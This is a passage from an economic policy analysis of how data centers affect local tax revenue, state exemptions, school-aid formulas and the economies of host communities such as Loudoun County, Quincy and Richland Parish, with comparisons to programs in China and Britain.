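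Computing equipment loses value quickly, but owners also replace it often. The earlier estimate of $14 million a year in property tax left out the hypothetical 100 MW data center's $3 billion of computing hardware. Suppose the county taxes this hardware at 1 percent, and its assessed value falls by a fifth of the original cost each year. The county collects $30 million in the first year, then $24 million, $18 million, $12 million and $6 million. If the owner replaces the servers every five years, that averages $18 million a year. If the owner waits seven years, the county collects the same $90 million over a longer period, and the average falls to about $13 million. Virginia officials still assume a five-year cycle but note that more companies are moving to a longer one.

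Alex Hubbard, a Berkeley Lab researcher, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) that replacing servers renews a tax base that would otherwise depreciate. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that older data centers in Loudoun County yield less tax, so the county has had to keep approving new ones. These accounts are compatible because replacement can hold revenue roughly steady, but Loudoun's budgets have relied on growth, which requires companies to add buildings or buy more expensive servers.

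Some states do not tax business equipment. Counties there collect property tax only on land and buildings, so they gain no property tax revenue when a data center's owner buys new servers.

### Loudoun County's windfall

Supporters of data centers cite Loudoun County more often than any other example. County officials put its data center revenue at about $895 million in fiscal 2025 (InsideNoVa, *Prince William County’s data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*) and expect $1.3 billion this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Data centers supplied 38 percent of the county's general fund from less than 3 percent of its land (Rizer, 2025, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*). They are worth $858 per square foot, compared with $182 for offices.

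Loudoun's property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. Rizer calculates that this saves the owner of an average home, worth $735,800, about $3,531 a year. But that calculation applies the 2012 rate to today's house prices, and when prices rise, a county has to lower its rate just to keep bills the same.

For fiscal 2026, Loudoun County Administrator Tim Hemstreet proposed cutting the property tax rate by six cents, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Five of those cents would only offset higher house prices, and the average bill would fall by $57, from $6,337 to $6,280. The next year the county kept the rate unchanged and the average bill was due to rise by about $141, though a cut in the vehicle tax offset some of that, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget,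 Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

Homeowners have still benefited, because the county gave them more services for roughly the same money. The fiscal 2026 proposal added 240 staff positions and increased local school funding by $123.4 million while the average bill fell slightly, which few American counties could do.

A struggling region is unlikely to repeat Loudoun's experience. Loudoun is a suburb of Washington, and America Online and other early internet companies built there in the 1990s along major fiber routes. Its population nearly doubled between 1990 and 2000. Fitch, one of the agencies that rate the county's debt, cites the county's diverse economy, strong employment and household incomes, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Bond agencies reaffirm Loudoun’s triple-A ratings*.

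Loudoun had financial trouble before the boom. Rizer told the Washington Examiner's *Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative* that homeowners carried 81 percent of the county's property tax base when he arrived, and that it lost about a third of its tax revenue in the housing crash. But a rich suburb with a housing slump is in a much better position than a remote county that has lost its main employers. Loudoun could attract dozens of facilities with different owners, while a remote county may attract only one campus and have to waive much of the tax to get it.

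Rural Louisa County, Virginia, is a closer comparison, and data center revenue there has helped pay for a lower tax on vehicles and other personal property. A county supervisor quoted in Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* would rather give homeowners rebates than cut the real estate rate, because a lower rate would also reduce the data centers' bills.

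A rebate for homeowners can cost a county much less than a cut in the tax rate. Suppose the hypothetical county has $2.4 billion of homes and taxes them at the same rate as the data center's $1.4 billion of land, buildings and other non-computing assets. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.9 percent would cost $3.8 million a year, of which $1.4 million would go to the data center's owner. A rebate could give homeowners the same benefit for $2.4 million.

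### What the exemptions cost

States mostly help data centers by waiving the sales tax on their equipment. In Virginia, a company generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million to qualify, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). In fiscal 2025, companies in the program invested $48.6 billion, including $33.2 billion in exempt equipment and software, and saved $1.9 billion in tax.

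Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives the more common figure for that year, $1.6 billion. SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers* explains that this figure includes both state and local sales taxes. The smaller figure is therefore probably the state's share.

When Virginia lawmakers renewed the exemption in 2016, officials expected it to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group in the state that favors collecting more of the tax. The 2025 cost was about 34 times that estimate. The group also cites JLARC's finding that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit.

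Companies in the program reported 1,610 new jobs in fiscal 2025, or about $1.2 million of waived tax per new job. But some of the $1.9 billion in waived tax was for replacement equipment at older sites, so it is fairer to count all 9,395 jobs. By that measure, the exemption cost about $207,000 per job in that one year, about twice the $100,000 salary assumed for workers at the hypothetical data center. The state waives the tax again whenever companies buy more servers.

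Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, estimates that states and localities have given up roughly $2 million for each permanent data center job, a figure Hubbard also gave Maine's council. This probably overstates what governments lost, because without the subsidies some of the companies would have built elsewhere and paid those governments nothing. It is a better measure of how generous the deals are for the jobs they bring.

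Texas now gives data centers more than $1 billion a year in sales tax breaks, and its program will soon be the most expensive in the country (Cobler and Mahajan 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). By July, the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that had qualified, and six of those 20 were out of compliance (Cobler 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*). If auditors chose the 20 because they looked suspicious, the overall failure rate would probably be lower than 30 percent. Only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidies disclose which companies receive them, according to Good Jobs First figures that Scott cites.

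### Whether the exemption brings the projects

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it, and has since used a rate as high as 100 percent. Timothy Bartik puts the share for ordinary incentives at 2 to 25 percent. JLARC attributed its high number to increased competition between states for data centers.

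A tax waiver raises revenue only if the but-for rate, the share of investment that would not have happened without the waiver, is higher than the share of the tax waived. The share waived in Virginia can be calculated from the Department of Taxation's estimates, assuming that the state bears 82 percent of the waived tax, as the $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion figures suggest.

| | Revenue with the exemption, over five years | Sales tax waived | But-for rate needed to break even |
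|---|---|---|---|
| State | $1.72 billion | $2.65 billion | 61% |
| Localities | $3.63 billion | $0.58 billion | 14% |
| Both | $5.35 billion | $3.23 billion | 38% |

Virginia and its localities collected $5.3 billion with the exemption. If, as JLARC estimates, 90 percent of the data center investment depended on the exemption, they would have collected only about $0.9 billion without it, so they gained about $4.4 billion. The department puts the gain at just $1.3 billion because it subtracts all of the waived tax as a cost, including tax on projects that would not have come without the exemption. If only 12 percent of the investment depended on the exemption, they would have collected $7.5 billion without it, so they lost $2.2 billion.

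The break-even rates are probably too low because the department's revenue estimates leave out local incentives and include taxes from about 22,000 additional jobs, a figure that comes from an input-output model.

The state gains only if the exemption changes most decisions about where to build, but localities can gain even if it changes few. Most of the local gain goes to the well-off localities near Washington where the industry is concentrated. If the exemption changes few decisions, taxpayers in the state's poorer southwest help subsidize the tax base of its rich northern suburbs.

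Bahar and Wright's results give some reason to doubt the 90 percent figure for hyperscale facilities. According to Brookings, they found that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites, and they conclude that power, land and fiber determine where those companies build. On the hypothetical $4.4 billion facility, 2 percent is $88 million. That could still determine the choice between two otherwise equal sites, but a company that can get power two years sooner in one state would probably give up $88 million to build there.

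In colocation counties, the figure is 62 percent, which is surprisingly high for a tax break worth about 6 percent of the price of equipment. This may be because the incentives include tax waived on tenants' machines, while the investment figure counts mostly the buildings. Taken at face value, the 62 percent figure suggests that incentives matter most for the facilities that bring the fewest jobs and rarely choose remote counties.

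JLARC made its 90 percent estimate before the recent shortage of grid capacity. Power availability now limits companies' choice of sites much more than it did in 2019, so the rate for new hyperscale sites is probably lower.

### States that changed course in 2026

Several states cut back their exemptions in 2026. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June (Corbley 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Arizona's budget froze the state's sales tax exemption through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Maine excluded new data centers from two tax-break programs, including one for business equipment.

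Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption, while the House wanted to extend it with more conditions. The state kept it and added the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). A tax on power has an advantage over a tax on servers because electricity use does not fall as equipment ages. A tax of 0.2 cents per kWh would raise $1 million in each year that the hypothetical data center uses 500 million kWh.

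Texas Governor Greg Abbott proposed ending the state's data center exemption after its cost far exceeded projections, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, plans to ask legislators to end the state's last exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year. Washington had already ended its exemption for replacement servers, which Ferguson's office expects to raise $60 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. A state that exempts only the first set of servers can therefore still collect substantial revenue by taxing their replacements.

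Some states are still adding exemptions. Kansas introduced its exemption in 2025. Iowa limited its sales tax exemption for new data centers to 10 or 15 years, but it also created a property tax exemption that starts in 2027.

Repealing the exemptions could raise the cost of new projects by 7 percent or more, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). Researchers will soon have a better test of whether that increase deters construction, because they can compare Pennsylvania and Arizona with similar states that kept their exemptions. If companies keep building at the same pace in both groups, few projects depended on the exemptions, but if they leave Pennsylvania and Arizona, JLARC's higher estimate of the but-for rate was closer to the truth.

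### How school-aid formulas can take back the gain

Many states estimate how much a school district needs to spend, subtract what it could raise from local property taxes, and pay the difference. A data center increases what the district could raise, so the state pays less. Hubbard told Maine's council that the state's formula works this way.

A tax abatement can become a loss for a town. Suppose a town assesses a new data center at $1 billion and has a tax rate of 1 percent, so the full tax is $10 million a year. If the town waives 80 percent, it collects $2 million.

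Suppose the state expects the district to raise 0.5 percent of its property value for schools. If the state's aid formula includes the whole $1 billion, the expected local contribution rises by $5 million and state aid falls by the same amount.

| | Tax collected per year | Cut in state school aid | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | $10 million | $5 million | +$5 million |
| 80% abatement, formula counts the full valuation | $2 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
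| 80% abatement, formula counts only the taxed part | $2 million | $1 million | +$1 million |

In the second case, the town would have been $3 million a year better off without the data center, even though the company pays $2 million in tax. The mayor can truthfully announce new revenue while the schools have to cut staff or the town has to raise everyone else's taxes.

A state cannot take away more aid than it was paying, so a wealthy district that gets only $500,000 a year can lose at most that amount, while a poor district that depends on the state could lose much more. The offset is therefore riskiest in the struggling places where the promised benefits of data centers are most appealing.

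If the state bases aid on property values from two years earlier, a district may also face its largest aid cut just as its servers are losing taxable value. Aid should recover later, but the district has to get through the years in between. Before officials agree to an abatement, they need to know which valuation the formula uses and how old it is. Hubbard advised Maine towns to do their own estimates of tax revenue, service costs and school-aid effects before approving a project.

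Sales tax exemptions can also reduce school funding directly, because some states set aside part of the sales tax for education. Perez's *Virginia schools losing millions from data center tax breaks* reports a Good Jobs First estimate that Virginia's exemption cost schools more than $250 million in 2025. Like the cost per job, this figure equals the actual loss only if the companies would have come without the exemption.

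### Dependence on one taxpayer

Even Loudoun, with its many data centers, has found the revenue hard to predict. One year the county overestimated it because companies upgraded equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to power grid problems. The next year its more cautious estimate was too low, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*.

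In 2023 the county created a reserve to cover such swings, with a target of 10 percent of yearly data center revenue. The fiscal 2026 proposal would bring it to about $128 million, or roughly seven weeks of data center revenue at the 2025 level, which can cover the shortfall from a bad forecast but not a long decline in revenue.

Loudoun County's reliance on data center revenue is still growing. Data centers account for 45 percent of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget and 69 percent of the increase in tax revenue, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The coalition, a local civic group, wants the county to slow its spending growth and use extra data center revenue to reduce borrowing. Spending by county departments grew an average of 10 percent a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027. Much of that spending goes to staff, whom the county will still have to pay if revenue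 stops growing. Since March 2025, every new data center there has needed individual approval, which will probably slow construction.

A remote county with a single campus would be much more exposed. Suppose the county has a budget of $40 million, of which the data center pays $14 million, or 35 percent. If the campus closed, a reserve equal to 10 percent of the data center's yearly tax would cover the lost revenue for about five weeks. If the county replaced the money by taxing homes worth $2.4 billion in total, the owner of a $200,000 house would owe about $1,170 a year on top of the $2,000 already due at a 1 percent rate.

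Even without closing the campus, the owner could cause problems by delaying new servers, appealing its assessment or asking for a longer abatement. Officials who rely on it for a third of their budget would find it hard to refuse its requests.

However, counties have some leverage because a company can't move a finished building. Prince William raised its tax rate on computers from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 in one year. Data centers' computer taxes rose by $57.5 million to nearly $124 million, and about $48 million of the increase came from the higher rate. Total data center revenue kept growing quickly, so there was no sign that companies were leaving. But Prince William is in the middle of the world's largest data center market, and a remote county that did the same might lose the next set of servers to another location.

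A county can limit the damage by spending data center money on one-time purchases. Loudoun's latest six-year building plan uses $347 million more in local taxes than the plan from two years earlier, but only $64 million more in borrowing. A county that pays for a school in cash still has the school if the data center closes. Fixed payments also help. Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated about $25 million over 20 years, or about $1.25 million a year regardless of the servers' age.

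### Revenue without jobs

A county that collects millions from a data center has passed one of the five tests of revitalization. Whether that counts as revival depends partly on what the county does with the money. If it cuts property taxes, homeowners have more to spend, but renters may see little of the benefit and the local economy changes little. If it keeps a hospital open or repairs the water system, residents and employers have more reason to stay.

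The best evidence that tax revenue can have lasting effects comes from the German border districts, where local governments kept investing after the aid ended. Quincy, Washington, where data centers pay more than half of local taxes, is a promising American case. But school districts with wind farms received large sums, and unemployment did not measurably fall, nor did test scores measurably rise. Money from a data center is likely to improve public services before it improves residents' chances of finding private-sector jobs, and it may never improve those chances.

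If the purpose is to get public money to struggling places, a state could also send it directly. A quarter of Virginia's $1.6 billion exemption is $400 million, enough to give 40 counties $10 million a year each. That is as much as a county could collect from a $1 billion data center at a 1 percent tax rate with no abatement, and counties would not need spare grid capacity to qualify. But the state could collect the $400 million only if enough companies would still build in Virginia without the exemption.

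## Case histories of host communities

Supporters of data centers probably cite Quincy, Washington, more often than any other place except Loudoun County. Microsoft presents the town as its answer to the backlash against data centers, according to OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer* (2026), and Maine's advisers have used it as a model for small towns. Quincy has hosted data centers since 2007, long enough to check the companies' figures against census and employment records. Most other host communities have a shorter history with data centers, and some have only announced projects.

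### Quincy, Washington

In 2000 Quincy was a farm town of 5,044 people, 20.9 percent of them poor, according to the census. All the property in town was worth $217 million in 1998, or roughly $43,000 per resident, according to city documents cited by the Everett Herald. Two nearby dams on the Columbia River produced some of the cheapest electricity in the country, and Microsoft and Yahoo opened their first Quincy data centers in 2007.

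Neither company got a local property tax break, according to FWEE's *Revenue soars in Washington town that became data center hub*. Both halted expansions when state officials decided that data centers did not qualify for a tax program meant for rural manufacturers. In 2009 Microsoft announced it was moving its Azure cloud servers out of the state, and in 2010 the legislature exempted equipment in rural data centers from sales tax. ProPublica, which investigated the exemption with The Seattle Times in 2024, found that several companies built or expanded in Oregon in 2011 and 2012, when the exemption briefly lapsed. So cheap power was enough to attract the first data centers, but taxes probably influenced whether some later ones went to Washington or Oregon.

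The tax base then grew sharply. Grant County's ten largest taxpayers paid $4.2 million in 2006 and $54.3 million in 2025, according to the state's Data Center Workgroup (2025), a panel convened by the governor that included Microsoft and Amazon. Seven of the ten are now data centers, six of them in Quincy. The city's own tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of property value to $0.88. As in Loudoun, rising house prices explain part of the fall, but a homeowner would pay the city more than in 2006 only if the house were worth more than about 3.6 times its 2006 price. Meanwhile, Quincy replaced its wastewater system, built a fire station and a city hall, and increased the share of its streets with sidewalks from 5 percent to about 80 percent.

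The most quoted number for Quincy, that seven facilities pay 57 percent of local taxes, is slightly off. Hubbard's briefing for the Maine Data Center Advisory Council took it from a Microsoft web page. The Tulsa Flyer, an Oklahoma news outlet that sent reporters to Quincy in January 2026, reports that the data centers pay 57 percent of the school district's property tax. They probably pay a higher share of the city's property tax. A state legislator who grew up there puts that share at about 75 percent in Michigan Public's *Washington's hydropower has created a data center boom* (2025).

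#### Did data centers cut poverty?

Hubbard's poverty figures need a bigger correction. Quincy's poverty rate fell from 20.9 percent in the 2000 census, before the first data center opened, to 13.1 percent in 2023, about half the drop given in Hubbard's briefing. The briefing reports a fall from 29 to 13 percent over the two decades in which Quincy hosted data centers, though it adds that other factors changed too. Those figures are for 2012 and 2023, and they come from a census survey that averages five years of responses. The 29.4 percent for 2012 therefore covers 2008 to 2012, when the country was in or just recovering from a deep recession and Quincy already had data centers.

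Estimates for such a small town are also very noisy. Better Cities Project, citing CNN, reports a rate of 6.2 percent for 2024, less than half the 13.1 percent that CensusDepth's *Quincy city, Washington* gives for 2023. Two consecutive five-year averages share four years of data, so for the average to drop by 6.9 points, the rate in 2024 alone would have to be about 34 points lower than in 2019. Sampling error is a much more likely explanation.

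Poverty in Quincy probably fell, and the arrival of well-paid newcomers can't explain the whole drop. About 1,980 of the town's 6,750 residents were poor at the 2012 rate, compared with about 1,040 of 7,922 in 2023. If all 1,980 had stayed in Quincy and remained poor, and the population had grown only by adding people who weren't poor, the poverty rate would still have been about 25 percent, not 13 percent. Either many residents escaped poverty, or poor families moved away and richer ones replaced them.

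Washington's rising minimum wage is another possible reason. It went from $9.04 an hour in 2012 to $15.74 in 2023. Someone working full time at the minimum wage earned about $18,800 in 2012, well below the poverty line of roughly $23,300 for a couple with two children. In 2023 such a worker earned about $32,700, just above a line of roughly $30,900. Many people in Quincy pack fruit or process potatoes, so the higher minimum wage could have lifted many families above the poverty line even without Microsoft's data centers.

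Population growth is also weak evidence of a data center effect. MATR's *Quincy, Washington's population increased by about 60% over two decades* (2026) presents this growth alongside the arrival of eight data center campuses. But Quincy grew by 35 percent in the 1990s and 34 percent in the 2000s, then by only 12 percent in the 2010s, its first full decade with data centers. Othello, in the next county, is a food-processing town without a data center industry. It grew by about 46 percent between 2000 and 2020, compared with 50 percent for Quincy.

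The reported improvement in school results also came before the new high school opened in 2019. The superintendent told the Tulsa Flyer that in 2014 fewer than 20 percent of graduates who went on to four-year colleges needed remedial courses, down from 38 percent a decade earlier.

#### Jobs, power and the cost to the state

The Workgroup counts about 900 direct data center jobs in Quincy, a lot for a town of 8,000, though many of the workers commute from larger cities. Microsoft (2025) reports 377 employees in Central Washington in 2024, so the other jobs must be with contractors or other owners, such as Sabey. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Grant County profile* (2026) shows only 750 information-sector jobs in the whole county, including those at telephone companies, probably because guards and electricians at the data centers count toward other industries. Nine hundred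 jobs would be about 2 percent of the county's 42,000, compared with 22 percent for agriculture.

There is much less evidence for the indirect jobs. Presenters to the Workgroup estimated 4 to 6 further jobs for each direct one, which would mean 3,600 to 5,400 more jobs, or 11 to 16 percent of the county's nonfarm employment. Microsoft counted 855 contractors and supported jobs, only about 2.3 for each of its employees.

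Microsoft also reports average compensation of $93,000, 1.7 times the regional average of $53,000. The Employment Security Department puts the county's average wage in 2025 at $66,309, which would make Microsoft's figure about 1.4 times the county average. Still, an entry-level technician without a degree earns about $60,000, nearly double the median individual income in Quincy.

Grant County, Washington, was still on the state's list of distressed areas sixteen years after its first data centers opened. The Employment Security Department's *Distressed areas list* includes counties where unemployment over three years is at least 20 percent above the state average. The county's unemployment rate in September 2026 was 4.0 percent, slightly below the state's, but September is a busy month on farms. In January it was 8.3 percent.

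Household electricity bills have risen more slowly than inflation, from an average of $70 a month in 2006 to about $106. The county's public utility charges large industrial customers about 50 percent more than it costs to serve them, and households, farmers and small businesses about 30 percent less. Residents of many other host areas fear the reverse, with households subsidizing large customers.

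Electrical capacity is the bigger constraint. The line that serves Quincy is full at 300 MW, and the data centers alone used 269 MW in 2024. A new line should open in late 2028. Until then, a food processor that wants to expand or a new factory might not be able to get the power it needs. Water is less of a constraint, because food processors use nearly six times as much as data centers.

The rest of the state helped pay for Quincy's success. Microsoft avoided $68.4 million in tax on its Washington data centers in 2023, according to ProPublica, and reports paying $26.4 million in property tax in Grant and Douglas counties in 2024. The only public audit of the exemption, in 2017, found that data centers had added $17.7 million to the two counties' property tax while the exemption waived $12.1 million of local sales tax. The exemption's effect on the counties' revenue therefore ranges from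 a gain of $17.7 million, if none of the companies would have come without it, to a loss of $12.1 million, if all of them would have.

### Oregon's host counties

Oregon has no sales tax to waive, so it competes by waiving property tax. Its enterprise zones are a place-based policy designed to attract employers to areas with low incomes or high unemployment. A company that builds in one usually pays no property tax on its new buildings and equipment for three to five years, and some rural counties can extend the exemption to 15 years.

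Washington therefore gives up mostly state revenue and leaves the host town's property tax alone, while Oregon's exemption reduces the budgets of the places it is supposed to help. Oregon towns can negotiate fees in return, but each negotiates alone with some of the largest companies in the world.

The Dalles had lost its aluminum plant before Google opened a data center there in 2006. The city had already put $10,000 toward a $1.8 million public fiber network. The network helped attract Google and repaid its construction loans more than three years early. According to Hubbard's briefing, the documented gain went to the network itself, with no measured improvement in home internet speeds. The Dalles is still a good example of a town building infrastructure that other customers could use.

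Google now pays about $5.4 million a year in property tax in The Dalles, with a 92 percent abatement, and has about 200 jobs there, according to *What other communities have experienced*, a briefing for residents from the city of Linn Valley. If those figures describe the same property in the same year, the full bill would be about $67 million, and the abatement would be worth about $310,000 a year per job. In *Two Towns on the Columbia River Show What a Data Center Deal*, real estate columnist Tayyeb (2026) attributes the difference between The Dalles and Quincy to the deal rather than the technology. This seems mostly right, but the towns also had different bargaining positions, because Quincy had working farms and food plants when Microsoft arrived, while The Dalles had an empty smelter.

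Prineville, in Crook County, is closer to the usual idea of a struggling town. Its timber mills had closed, the tire retailer Les Schwab had moved its headquarters to nearby Bend, and local unemployment approached 20 percent after the 2008 crash. Facebook opened a data center there in 2011 with a 15-year tax exemption, and Apple followed. Unemployment then fell a long way, but it fell almost everywhere in the 2010s, and Bend was one of the fastest-growing cities in the country. Prineville's record alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of the recovery came from the data centers.

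In Morrow County, where Amazon has built a large cluster of data centers around the river port of Boardman, the dispute is about water quality. Many household wells there contain unsafe levels of nitrate, and the county declared an emergency in 2022. Farms and food processors are the main cause, but the data centers send used cooling water into the same wastewater system, which spreads it on fields. Local officials still approved further tax exemptions for Amazon in 2023, worth an estimated $1 billion over 15 years.

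Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira (2026), in *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, count 111 operating data centers in the state and find that they generally support few permanent jobs. All the hyperscale sites are in eastern Oregon, so the zones seem to have steered a great deal of investment toward rural counties, or at least coincided with it. Future investment may go elsewhere, since western Oregon has a larger share of the 32 facilities that companies are planning or building than it has of existing sites. Of those 32, 19 are wholesale sites, whose owners lease large blocks of space to major tenants.

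### Sites meant for factories

Existing power lines and roads can make the site of a closed or cancelled factory attractive for a data center. The data center then takes the place of specific jobs that the town lost or never got.

**Jay, Maine.** The Androscoggin paper mill in Jay closed in 2023, when it employed about 230 people. Developers want to spend $550 million converting it into a data center. In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new data centers, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped the Jay project. As Yue and Zeng note, Mills supported a pause in principle, so one town's hopes for the project determined state policy.

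The data center probably won't replace the mill's jobs. At Epoch AI's costs, $550 million would pay for about 39 MW if it covers only the building and its electrical equipment, or about 12 MW if it also covers servers. At the MIT estimate of 2.74 local jobs per megawatt, even 39 MW would mean about 110 jobs, less than half as many as the mill had at the end. Maine's school-aid formula would probably also offset some of the new tax revenue. The project could still be worthwhile, since the alternative may be an empty mill.

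**Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.** In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised to invest up to $10 billion in a display factory in Mount Pleasant and employ up to 13,000 people. Wisconsin offered about $3 billion, mostly as tax credits that depended on hiring and investment, so the state paid out little when Foxconn did not build the factory. A new agreement in 2021 cut the planned jobs to 1,454. Local governments were less protected because they had borrowed heavily to buy land, remove homes, and build roads and water mains.

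Microsoft started buying the land in 2023 and has since committed more than $7 billion. It expects about 800 permanent jobs at its first two data centers there, about 6 percent of the number Foxconn promised. Taxes on the new buildings go first toward repaying the local debt, so it will be some time before much of the money reaches schools or lowers residents' tax bills.

In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) see southeastern Wisconsin as an early example of a better arrangement than the standard deal, which they think leaves little lasting gain. Microsoft has supported an academy at a local technical college that aims to train more than 1,000 students in five years, and a laboratory in Milwaukee that by the fall of 2025 had helped several dozen Wisconsin companies use AI. But they concede that these efforts were not part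 of a single negotiated agreement, so the village may have no way of enforcing them. If the academy meets its target, it will train more people than Microsoft's first two data centers will employ, so many graduates will have to find work elsewhere.

A fair comparison for Microsoft's campus would include the warehouses or ordinary factories that might have been built there instead, because the land lies between Chicago and Milwaukee and already had roads, water and power. Some of them would have employed more people per acre, though they probably would not have paid as much tax.

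**Richland Parish, Louisiana.** Richland Parish (a parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county) has about 20,000 residents, roughly a quarter of whom are poor. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data center there, on farmland the state had acquired years earlier in the hope of attracting a car factory. The plan called for at least 500 permanent jobs and about 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Meta has since greatly expanded its plans.

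The 5,000 workers equal a quarter of the parish's population. Hubbard told Maine's council that the largest documented harms, including rent spikes and displacement, came from projects that were large relative to their host community. By that measure, Richland Parish has more reason to worry than almost any other host. If the first 2,000 MW employs 500 people, the project will provide 0.25 jobs per megawatt, compared with 3.3 per megawatt used by Quincy's data centers in 2024. Five hundred jobs would still matter in a place this small if local people get them.

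Louisiana passed a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2024 that requires only 50 permanent jobs and a $200 million investment. Entergy, the local utility, is building three gas power plants mainly to serve Meta, and state regulators approved them in August 2025. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, while gas plants usually run for at least 30. Other customers could end up paying for equipment that a data center no longer needs, a risk that the Data Center Workgroup's *Preliminary Report* (2025) warns about in Washington.

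Meta's data center in Richland Parish has no operating record yet. Any jump in the parish's employment or sales tax during 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from construction, though Meta's supporters and opponents will both be tempted to attribute it to other causes.

### National programs in China and Britain

China and Britain have tried to steer data centers to particular regions, instead of mainly bidding for them as American states do.

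Guizhou, in southwest China, is one of the country's poorest provinces, with cool weather and cheap electricity. In the mid-2010s the central government made it the first national pilot zone for big data. The three state telecom companies built large data centers near the provincial capital, and in 2018 Apple moved its mainland Chinese users' iCloud data to a company owned by the province. In 2022 the government extended the idea with a plan called "East Data, West Computing", which named eight national computing hubs. The western hubs, including Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, were to store and process data for the rich eastern cities, taking work that can tolerate a delay, such as backups and model training.

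Guizhou was among China's fastest-growing provinces in the 2010s. Officials have credited big data, but the province was also borrowing heavily to build expressways, bridges and high-speed railways, and it moved nearly 2 million people out of remote villages. Its growth fell to 1.2 percent in 2022, and in 2023 a provincial research office admitted that Guizhou could not resolve its debts on its own. Because the data centers were still there, the slowdown suggests that construction and borrowing had produced much more of the earlier growth than the data centers had.

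Chinese economists have published many difference-in-differences studies of the big-data pilot zones. The studies typically report gains in innovation or productivity, but they are of limited use for judging Guizhou. The later zones included Shanghai, the Beijing region and the Pearl River Delta, so an average gain across all the zones could come entirely from the richest. The zones also came with data-sharing rules and support for software firms, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the data centers. "East Data, West Computing" is a cleaner test because it moves the computing without moving its users, but it is too recent to have long-run results. Evidence on which firms cluster around data centers gives some reason for pessimism about the long-run effects, since programmers can use the computing from Shanghai.

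Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025. Sites in a zone get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, and must be able to reach at least 500 MW. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, which is not a struggling region. The later ones, in North East England, Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland, fit that description much better. One of the North East sites, near Blyth, was going to have a battery factory until the factory's developer, Britishvolt, collapsed in 2023.

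The government promised each zone £5 million for skills and for helping local firms adopt AI. It also promised discounts on electricity from 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more power than the grid can carry south. At the full discount, a 500 MW data center running at 75 percent of capacity would save about £79 million every year, over 15 times the zone's £5 million. The discount may be good energy policy if the power would otherwise go to waste. As regional policy, it has the same weakness as the Japanese and American tax breaks, because the company can spend the savings anywhere.

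The government promised thousands of jobs with each announcement, including more than 5,000 in the North East. These totals are forecasts that combine construction and permanent jobs, so they call for the same caution as the American ones. No zone is old enough for anyone to compare the promised jobs with several years of local employment records.

### What separates the better outcomes

| Place | Residents | Permanent data center jobs | Jobs per 100 residents |
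|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy | about 8,000 | about 900 | 11 |
| The Dalles | about 16,000 | about 200 | 1.3 |
| Mount Pleasant | about 27,000 | 800 expected | 3.0 |
| Richland Parish | about 20,000 | 500 expected | 2.5 |

Quincy is far ahead of the others, even if many of its workers live elsewhere. Its data centers also have several owners, so losing one would hurt less. Companies have kept building there or nearby for about 20 years. An electrician told Michigan Public that data centers had employed thousands of construction workers in the area almost every year since 2005. Those workers have never all left, so the effect on the town is unknown. The owner of a pizzeria that caters to them told the same reporter that the prospect was "a little scary."

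Quincy's best decision was probably to keep the property tax. Other towns could copy that, as well as the county utility's practice of charging data centers more than it costs to serve them. The hydropower would be harder to copy. Even Grant County has run out of the surplus that made it attractive, and its 79 pending applications would together need about twice as much power as Seattle. A town that has to build new gas plants for its data center is starting from a much worse position than Quincy did in 2007.

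Quincy was also never in decline. It was poor, but its population had grown by a third in the decade before the data centers came, and its main industry was healthy. Even if data centers caused every improvement there, that would show only that they can make a growing farm town richer, not that they can revive a mill town that people are leaving. Prineville and The Dalles are better guides to that question, but the data centers' contribution there is much harder to separate from other causes.

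Famous cases can mislead because of how they became famous. Suppose 20 rural towns get a data center and it makes no difference to poverty in any of them. Poverty will still fall a lot in a few towns for other reasons, and rise in a few others. Companies will publicize the towns that improved, opponents will publicize the ones that got worse, and every fact in both sets of stories may be accurate. Quincy's improvement is consistent with Yue and Zeng's finding of negligible average gains in less populous counties.

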